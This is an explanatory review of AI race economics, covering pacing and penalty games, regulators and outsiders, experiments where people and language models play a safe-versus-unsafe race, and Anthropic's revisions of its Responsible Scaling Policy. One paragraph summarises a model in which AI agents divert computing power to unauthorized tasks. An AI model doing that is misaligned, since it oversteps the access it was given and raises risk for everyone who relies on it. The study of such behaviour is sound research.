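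The subsidies must be public, since each player has to know that the other's incentives have changed. Heijmans also warns that a policymaker who doesn't know which outcome is best can do harm by intervening too strongly. The US Navy's early preference for light-water nuclear reactors helped that design dominate the industry, although Heijmans cites evidence that two competing designs were better. A regulator could likewise lock firms into a slowdown that proves unnecessary.

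Information can sometimes replace subsidies. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies a large population choosing between two actions, where each person can reconsider only at random times. A policymaker says nothing as long as enough people take the action it prefers. If too many abandon that action, the policymaker releases evidence that will probably make people slightly more confident in it but has a small chance of making them much less confident.

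For instance, people might think there is a 50 percent chance that the preferred action is best regardless of what others do. New evidence could have a 90 percent chance of raising this to 52 percent and a 10 percent chance of lowering it to 32 percent, which keeps the average at 50. If people still stay away, the policymaker releases more evidence of the same kind. Everyone can foresee that these small increases will probably bring the others back, so nobody has a reason to leave. In the main version of the model, the policymaker never has to release anything. It would be willing to keep its promise if it had to, so it doesn't need a commitment device.

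A public testing body might try something similar by publishing new assessments of danger whenever developers sped up. But it would be hard to justify withholding safety evidence while they behaved well. The body could avoid withholding evidence by running extra tests only after developers sped up, though it would learn less until then.

### Does restraint encourage restraint?

Both results assume strategic complementarity, meaning a player has more reason to take an action when others take it too. The penalty game has this property because a firm that paces instead of racing gains f − 1 if its rival paces but only f − 2 if its rival races.

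In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is true of tied firms in the middle range of hazards but not of a leader and a follower. Under the pacing strategies, the follower races while the leader holds back. If the follower slowed down, it would take longer to catch up, and the leader would have less reason to wait for it. A subsidy that rewarded every firm for slowing down could therefore cause the leader to race for longer.

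Both results also need conditions under which a player would choose the preferred action even if nobody else did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm tied with a committed racer never faces such conditions, so it would not pace even if the evidence became more alarming. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state does face them if the catastrophe would be severe enough.

Staged deployment can even reverse the pattern if firms learn from each other's releases. In a two-firm version of the earlier two-period example, each firm can deploy one unit, the technology is dangerous with probability 0.3, and nobody can withdraw a release. A release in the first period shows both firms whether the technology is dangerous, but they learn nothing if both wait.

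| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Firm waits | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Each firm would like the other to go first, but would rather go first itself than have both wait. If a regulator paid each firm more than 0.1 for waiting, both would wait and then release without knowing whether the technology was safe. The regulator would do better to choose one firm to run the trial. If being first to market brought a large reward, both firms might instead release at once.

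How rivals respond can also depend on how many there are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models N labs that each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π, such as commercial leadership. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize, relative to that rival, by 2.5.

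When N labs start at equal speeds and one slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize Π is worth more than N(N − 2) times B, and speed up if it is worth less. The slowdown improves the other labs' chances of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages them to slow down. With three or more labs, it also makes a further lead more valuable, which encourages them to speed up. If there are only two labs, the second always slows down too. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times B for the others to slow down, and with five, more than 15 times B.

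The prospects are better in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where competitors slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution. But a policymaker can't count on that response without knowing how the prize for winning the race compares with the rest of a firm's business.

### One firm's restraint and a common rule

Gan compares voluntary restraint by one of three labs with a rule that limits all three. The baseline uses the same assumptions about AI progress and danger as Gan's single-lab model. When the labs race, each spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe over 18 months is 75 percent.

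| Research share under the limit | Rivals' share if one lab adopts it | Risk if one lab adopts it | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The 0.06 percent limit maximizes the labs' combined payoff and extends the 18 months to 69. A lab that adopts the limit alone achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own restraint, since the risk would be about 61 percent even if its rivals didn't respond.

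The labs race because each ignores part of the danger it creates and each wants the prize. Gan measures the combined effect by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The monthly discount rate, r, is 0.25 percent. κ measures how much finishing early improves a lab's odds and equals 0.075. π, which Gan sets at one half, is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, the result is about 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, it is only 0.25 percentage points, because the industry takes all the danger into account and someone wins the prize either way.

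With a single firm, a regulator might correct the incentive problem by making the firm bear the full cost of the danger it creates. Doing the same with all three labs would lower the risk from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the competition for the prize instead would lower it to 12 percent, with each lab still ignoring two thirds of the danger it created. A common rule addresses both problems and lowers the risk to 6 percent.

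This ranking depends on how dangerous full-speed development is. Gan chose the value of κ that makes the labs race at the assumed 50 percent research share. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, making labs answer for their own danger cuts research to 3.1 percent, while ending the contest cuts it only to 5.2 percent. No value of κ produces the assumed race if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent.

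A rule can also regulate safety work without limiting speed. If every lab must raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research. The risk falls to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if a common rule on research also applies. Gan probably overstates how much labs would speed up, because the model leaves out revenue from current customers, whom a real lab would be reluctant to stop serving.

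The model also fixes each lab's research share for the whole period, so labs can't punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond this way, which is why voluntary pacing can last.

### The number of firms

In Gan's model, each additional lab strengthens the incentive to race, because every lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival it could take the prize from.

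| Racing labs | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Months | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 points | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 points | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 points | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Four labs spend the maximum on research, leaving 5 percent for safety. These figures assume that, at a given research share, adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total hazard. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, competition's effect on incentives peaks at three labs, and labs may slow down as more enter. Total risk still rises with each added lab up to five, the largest number Gan reports.

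*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also links more firms to more danger, but its results complicate rules that restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster depends on the number of firms. Above a critical number, where winning the race has a negative expected value, more resources make disaster more likely. With fewer firms, more resources can make development safer, because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could increase the danger.

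Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind that model, favours combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. The model also suggests that private competitors might become more cautious if a government entered the race with a project that put safety before speed, an unusual case in which an additional developer can lower the risk.

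A rule that treats all firms alike can have different effects on each. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies whose AI agents divert computing power to unauthorized tasks, which raises the risk of a loss for everyone. In a numerical example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity in one industry makes people better off, while the same kind of charge in the other makes them worse off. The effects differ because investment in one industry changes prices, and therefore the AI agents' incentives, in the other. The companies in the model use AI rather than race to develop it, so the example doesn't show that a uniform charge on developers would fail, but it is a reason to check such a charge before applying it.

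### Firms outside the rule

If the danger depends on the most capable system, a pause that covers only some developers holds back the frontier only until an outsider catches up. Suppose the covered firms stop for 12 months and the nearest outsider is four months behind. If the outsider keeps its usual speed, the frontier stands still for four months and then advances again, so the last eight months of the pause add no further delay.

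The outsider may slow down or speed up when the leaders pause. If it learns from their products and published research, it will slow down when they stop producing more. If it attracts their customers, investors and staff, it may speed up. A regulator therefore needs to know both how far behind the outsider is and why.

The covered firms need a rule for what happens when the outsider catches up with them. If they stay paused, they lose their lead without slowing progress at the frontier. If they resume immediately, the outsider effectively decides when their pause ends. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy lets a firm race when it falls behind, which deters a rival that responds to incentives but would not restrain an outsider determined to continue.

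Open publication could also weaken the motive to race. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier and none can gain a lead. Each lab then bears the full effect of its own research on the danger, so they all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan acknowledges that current practice is far from this. Labs keep some of their research private, and delays in publishing the rest give them a head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which could use whatever the labs published.

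### When firms judge the same evidence differently

Firms may also disagree about whether a pause should end. Suppose the next step is dangerous, and each of five firms has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. This problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, can arise even if every firm cares only about the public good, because the most optimistic firm decides what happens.

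A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring several firms to agree before any of them proceeds, but this requirement will also block more safe steps. The last column assumes that each firm has an 80 percent chance of recognizing a safe step.

| Rule for going ahead | Chance of taking a dangerous step | Chance of taking a safe step |
|---|---|---|
| Any firm may decide | 67% | More than 99% |
| Three of the five must agree | 6% | 94% |
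| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

These numbers depend on the firms making independent mistakes. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would be wrong together 20 percent of the time under any of the three rules. A regulator that wanted voting to protect against mistakes would need assessors who used different methods.

Sharing results can help even without a vote. Suppose a firm initially thinks danger and safety are equally likely, then lowers the probability of danger to 20 percent after its own test indicates safety. If it then learns that the other four firms' independent tests all indicated danger, the probability rises to 98 percent. A firm that cared about safety would stop. But it has to trust the other firms' results, and a firm that is falling behind might exaggerate the danger to delay a leader.

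In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of a single firm under an adaptive speed limit, the firm's private information can only help society relative to the guaranteed payoff, because a firm that stops below the cap has a good reason to. But when several firms share the market, one firm's well-founded caution may only leave room for another firm's mistake.

### One regulator for all firms

A regulator with authority over every developer could restore much of the simpler model. It could combine the firms' test results, set the pace and punish anyone who went too fast. If the punishment were certain and severe enough, no firm would need to worry about a rival racing ahead.

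The regulator still couldn't apply the single-firm cap to each firm separately. In the two-period example, when waiting reveals nothing, the best cap is one unit in the first period, which yields society 0.9. If two firms may each release one unit, society gets only 0.4 when both release at once, and 0.2 when each waits for the other to go first. The regulator therefore has to limit the total and choose who goes first. The firm that goes first expects 0.2 and the one that waits expects 0.7, so a payment of 0.25 from the second to the first would leave them equal. If the danger depended only on the most capable system, the regulator could give every firm the same cap without dividing a total among them.

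To run a common rule, the regulator would need information from inside each company. It would need to know how capable unreleased models were, because the most advanced system might not be public. To enforce a research limit like Gan's, it would also have to measure how much computing power each lab used for capability research, and check that labs weren't labelling this work as safety research or customer service. It would need all the firms' test results, including unfavourable ones, and an independent estimate of how fast safety was improving.

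Labs would still be tempted to cheat. Slowing all of them equally leaves their relative positions unchanged, so a secret advance is as useful as before. In Gan's model, if one of three evenly matched labs secretly gained a year, its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33 to 55 percent. Late detection would therefore undermine the rule even if the regulator had full legal authority.

A national regulator's authority would probably stop at the border, so it would have to treat foreign developers as firms outside the rule and estimate their speed and distance from the frontier without being able to inspect them.

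## How people and language models behave in simplified AI races

The models described so far assume that each firm works out what serves it best and expects its rivals to do the same. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han instead paid members of the public to play a small game in which two companies race. For the companion study *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models and extended it to larger groups.

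### The game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service that connects researchers with paid participants. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each player first picked one of six gambles, to measure their appetite for risk. The computer then matched players in anonymous pairs and told each player to act as a company racing for "technological supremacy", but the instructions didn't mention AI.

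In every round, both players chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time. SAFE moved a player's company forward by 1 step and UNSAFE by 1.5. The players then saw both choices and the progress, earnings and risk built up so far. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth and each later round. It ran for nine rounds on average, and the players didn't know which would be the last.

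Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. These earnings mattered far less than the prize, which was 100 points for the company that finished ahead, or 50 each for a tie. Participants received £2 for taking part, plus a bonus of £2 per 100 points, capped at £5.

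A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was

maximum risk × (unsafe rounds / all rounds).

The winner's maximum risk of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and the rules were otherwise identical. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had worked unsafely in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. A company that finished behind kept its small earnings and faced no setback.

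### What the payoffs predict

Suppose each player always makes the same choice, and let p be the maximum risk. In a race of average length, a player can expect the following number of points.

| Player | Rival | Player's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p) |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
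| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p) |

Safe play is the best response to a safe rival once p reaches about 0.515, and to an unsafe rival once p reaches about 0.921. So only unsafe play is stable below 0.515, only safe play is stable above 0.921, and both are stable in between. Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when p exceeds about 0.13, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma between 0.13 and 0.515 and a coordination problem between 0.515 and 0.921. The 60 and 90 percent groups both played in the coordination range, and no group played above it.

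The players could also change course during the race, which undermines a strategy of always working safely. A player who works unsafely only in the first round, against a rival who always works safely, finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe round in nine creates only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the player expects about 99 points instead of 59.

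Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. With these added, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 10 and 60 percent risk, the equilibrium strategies start unsafe and stay unsafe against each other. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy. Against an unsafe rival, this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it loses the prize but avoids the setback.

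### What people did

From the second round on, players chose unsafe work 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected safer play at 90 percent than at 60, but unsafe play was slightly more common at 90, by less than one percentage point (p = 0.84). They also expected players' risk preferences to affect how safely they played, but the gamble a player chose, which measured that preference, didn't predict unsafe play.

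Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent risk group after seeing the earlier results. Its players chose unsafe work about 8 points more often than the other two groups, a difference that was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.049). But the groups played at different times and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, they could no longer distinguish the effect of the risk level from zero.

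They then looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. The table shows how several circumstances changed the odds of an unsafe choice in the fullest version of their statistical model. The intervals are calculated from the model's coefficients and standard errors.

| Circumstance | Odds multiplied by | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rival unsafe in the last round, when the player was safe and the two were level | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
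| Player one step further behind, after both were safe | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Player unsafe in the first round | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Maximum risk of 60 percent instead of 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Maximum risk of 90 percent instead of 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

If a player had a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe work, the first effect would raise that chance to about 65 percent and the second to about 57 percent.

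The rival's last choice is the stronger predictor, although its estimated strength depends on the method. In the preplanned analysis, which allows the overall level of unsafe play to differ between pairs, an unsafe choice by the rival multiplies the odds of unsafe play by only 1.3, with an interval from just under 1.0 to 1.8. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

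The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe work is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the model leaves out the first-round choice (p = 0.11). It also applies only after both players have chosen safe work. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who are further ahead are slightly more likely to choose unsafe work again. This could be because unsafe work puts people ahead, so the leaders include many of the players most willing to take risks. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

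*Dynamic Patent Races* offers a contrast.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of players competed by investing in research. Players invested most when they were level, leaders invested somewhat less, and followers invested least. Falling behind may discourage people when catching up takes effort, but tempt them to take a risk when that is all catching up requires. In the AI race game, followers have little to lose by taking the risk, because they have little without the prize.

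### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues compared these results with those of seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, several of them small, inexpensive versions. Each model played 30 two-company races against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. It was 56 percent for people and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

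The next table gives the percentage of unsafe choices at each maximum risk for five of the models. Each model's figure comes from only ten races, and the figures for people leave out the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 64.0 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
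| 60 percent | 55.8 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 80.1 | 49.6 | 15.1 |
| 90 percent | 56.4 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 69.9 | 56.7 | 14.5 |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no steady response. Claude Opus 5 changed most, choosing unsafe work almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. Its overall unsafe rate of 33 percent implies it was mostly safe at 60 percent too. This pattern gives two identical players the highest payoff, since mutual safety yields more once the maximum risk exceeds 13 percent. But a model playing its own copy has an advantage that rival companies lack, because the copy is likely to reason the same way.

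People's play varied more than any model's. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar sequences of choices and positions from the first five rounds, and it found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but all of Claude Opus 5's races and 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into just two patterns that began with both players choosing safety. The contrast arises partly because the study compared 340 different people with repeated runs of the same model. Even so, a model can match the average person's rate of unsafe play, as GPT-5.4-nano nearly did, without reproducing how people behave.

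Instructions affected the models far more than appetite for risk affected people. Pham and colleagues tried six descriptions of a company's executive in the prompt. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

A model may also choose moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, 685 test questions. It was right 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent when working out the next state of the race and 17 percent when working out expected payoffs. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but this test doesn't show that they do.

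### Races with three to five companies

Safety is harder to sustain with more companies, because a tie splits the prize more ways while a company that alone works unsafely still wins all 100 points. The second column below shows the results of the earlier calculation with the payoffs for larger groups. With three or more companies, it is also stable for every company to work unsafely at any maximum risk below 100 percent, because a lone safe company wins no prize and earns zero or negative points in each round.

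The last two columns show how often the two OpenAI models made unsafe choices, averaged over the three risk levels. Pham and colleagues report results for larger groups only for these two models.

| Companies | Maximum risk above which universal safety is stable | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 78% | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 83% | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew, although *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* predicts more danger with more firms.

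These players had only two options, however, while the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* can shift resources gradually between speed and safety. The evidence is also thin, with ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, for example, GPT-5-nano's rate was 18 percent with three companies (95 percent interval 14 to 23), 30 percent with four (26 to 35) and 21 percent with five (18 to 25). The true uncertainty is larger, because those intervals treat every decision as independent even though decisions in the same race affect each other.

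GPT-5.4-nano's rate was about 55 percent in two-company races, well below its rate in the larger groups. Pham and colleagues caution against attributing the difference to the number of rivals, because they ran no matched two-company condition and the larger groups also had different payoffs and longer prompts.

In these larger races, one model's choices varied with its company's position. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. With prompts describing a bold executive, the order reversed, to 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that frequent unsafe work puts a company in the lead, a problem that also complicates the human results.

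### From players to companies

In both studies, a setback takes away the winner's earnings and harms no one else, so a player's caution protects only that player. Such a setback is more like a failed product or a ruinous lawsuit than a catastrophe that would also destroy rivals' profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that slows down also makes its rival safer, and a follower can race to catch up without adding to the danger. Catching up this way counts as unsafe in the experiments, so they can't show whether people would adopt a pacing strategy.

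The stakes also differ from those in a real AI race. A prize of £2 may be too small to make people calculate carefully, and a player who doesn't win it is no worse off than before. An AI company that falls behind still has customers, staff and investors to protect, which could make it either more cautious or more desperate. Its decisions also pass through executives, boards and lawyers, and it competes for years instead of nine rounds.

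Players in these races saw each other's choices immediately but couldn't negotiate, inspect each other's work or make binding promises. Real developers have many ways to communicate, but their information about rivals is slow and partial. If they also tend to answer unsafe work with unsafe work, restraint would be valuable when rivals could see it, as players in the experiments automatically did.

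Role-playing exercises include more of these features but allow less experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which participants play governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. The companies generally raced. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, through a public-private partnership or nationalisation. Even after players agreed to slow down, deception was common and trust was hard to build.

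These observations come from three senior facilitators' recollections in structured interviews, not from a comparison of sessions under different rules. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its set-up already resembles a race, so how often players race is a poor estimate of how often real companies would. The game is more useful for identifying what to add next to a simple experiment, such as private messages between players, the ability to hide unsafe work, and a government that can impose a slowdown.

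## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its 2026 revision

AI developers have tried to make restraint more believable by publishing the conditions under which they would pause. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, even if its rivals did not pause. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with one that depends on what its rivals do.

### The case for if-then commitments

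Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, argued for them in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

Karnofsky's main example is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Its developer must reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice and make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights, the numbers that would let them run it without its safeguards. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing once there are signs that the capability is near.

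Karnofsky thought people could agree on such a rule without agreeing on when AI would become dangerous. Those who expect danger soon get safeguards soon, and those who don't have to do little more than test their models. The rule also gives test designers a definite question to answer. They can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon with a model's help, so they start with easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the dangerous capability, but one that passes may be far from it too, so a cautious developer acts before the evidence is conclusive.

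Voluntary commitments were also meant as trial versions of rules that governments could later enforce. By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they intended to have one. Karnofsky hoped developers would start competing to build better safeguards, because they couldn't release powerful models without them. That incentive is much weaker if some competitors can release their models without such safeguards.

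### What each version promised

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that under this policy Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The table compares the policy's main versions. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who help choose Anthropic's board.

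| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed capability | Substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, for example with bioweapons | Reaches a set threshold for weapons or AI research | Could help make such weapons, commit sabotage with catastrophic effects, or double the pace of AI progress |
| Required safeguard | Protection against theft by non-state attackers, and strong barriers to misuse | Similar protection, defined more by results than by specific measures | Anthropic's own plans, plus a higher standard that depends on rivals |
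| If it is missing | Pause development and deployment | Don't train or deploy | Delay only if certain conditions about rivals hold |
| Who decides | Anthropic, using tests approved by its board | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on risks from rivals |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |

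In its changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic describes the promise it carried over from 2023 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. For AI that can automate research, this means showing that even a leading state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider could either, including the chief executive.

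Anthropic promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
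- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make the strong argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay anything. It doesn't promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards.

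Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic can therefore still choose to be cautious, but a rival can't predict from this wording when it will. Another revision let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

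### Why Anthropic changed the promise

Anthropic's main reason for the revision was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

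The two-firm pacing model partly supports this reasoning. At moderate hazards, a rival can exploit an unconditional promise to go slowly, so making the promise conditional was sensible in principle. Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe. That would be true only if keeping Anthropic near the frontier improves safety by more than its own progress reduces it, whether directly or by speeding up rivals.

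Anthropic also found it hard to specify tests and safeguards years ahead. The 2023 policy treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. By 2024 Anthropic had decided that the level of capability it first considered didn't require them. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. A fixed list of tests could therefore trigger a needless pause or fail to trigger a necessary one.

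### What a revisable promise is worth

Critics say that a promise commits a company to little if the company can rewrite it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among the Anthropic decisions that he thought conflicted with its public image, because that version dropped the unilateral commitment to slow or stop. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin also objected that Anthropic had created a weaker compliance framework alongside the policy, with no binding rules on internal use of its models. Amodei replied by citing decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees that they did. These decisions are evidence of Anthropic's priorities, but a rival can't tell from them what Anthropic will do next time.

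The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author pushed for the revision from inside Anthropic, accepts part of the criticism. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the author says that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

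Anthropic had relaxed some requirements before the 2026 revision. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to design the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, but it also benefited from the changes and was the one judging whether its reasons were good enough.

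A promise can bind a firm without a contract if breaking it would damage the firm's reputation. In the penalty game at f = 1.5, a firm that would lose more than 0.5 in recruits, customers or political goodwill by racing does best to pace, whatever its rival does. Its reputation works like a deposit. But a firm that can revise its promise will do so if it would lose less by revising it than by breaking it. If the firm would lose 2 by breaking the promise and 0.2 by revising it, the deposit is worth only 0.2, which is too little to guarantee pacing.

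Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. If it had to announce a weaker commitment a year ahead, it could still correct mistakes, and it could strengthen safeguards immediately, but it couldn't drop a commitment as soon as keeping it became expensive.

Nobody has measured how much the 2026 revision hurt Anthropic. Its shares began trading that November, and the company reached a value of $2 trillion on the first day, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors may have preferred the looser promise, so the valuation is weak evidence of how much the revision hurt Anthropic's standing with safety researchers or regulators.

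Reputation might also influence rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the penalty game, if pacing brings a firm recruits worth 0.3, this has the same effect on its choice as raising the penalty for racing by 0.3. At f = 0.8, that would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

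Amodei gives no figures, and he is defending his own company's strategy. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care much about, which would mislead other companies about its value. Recruitment is also more likely to spread cheap, visible practices, such as publishing risk reports, than a pause that costs billions.

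### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind take account of rivals

The early pause clauses that Karnofsky quotes from other companies depended only on the developer's own model. OpenAI would not deploy a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk remained above "high". Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or add other protections such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready.

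OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks both take account of other developers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allows the company to lower its required safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, since they achieve much less if only one company adopts them, and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

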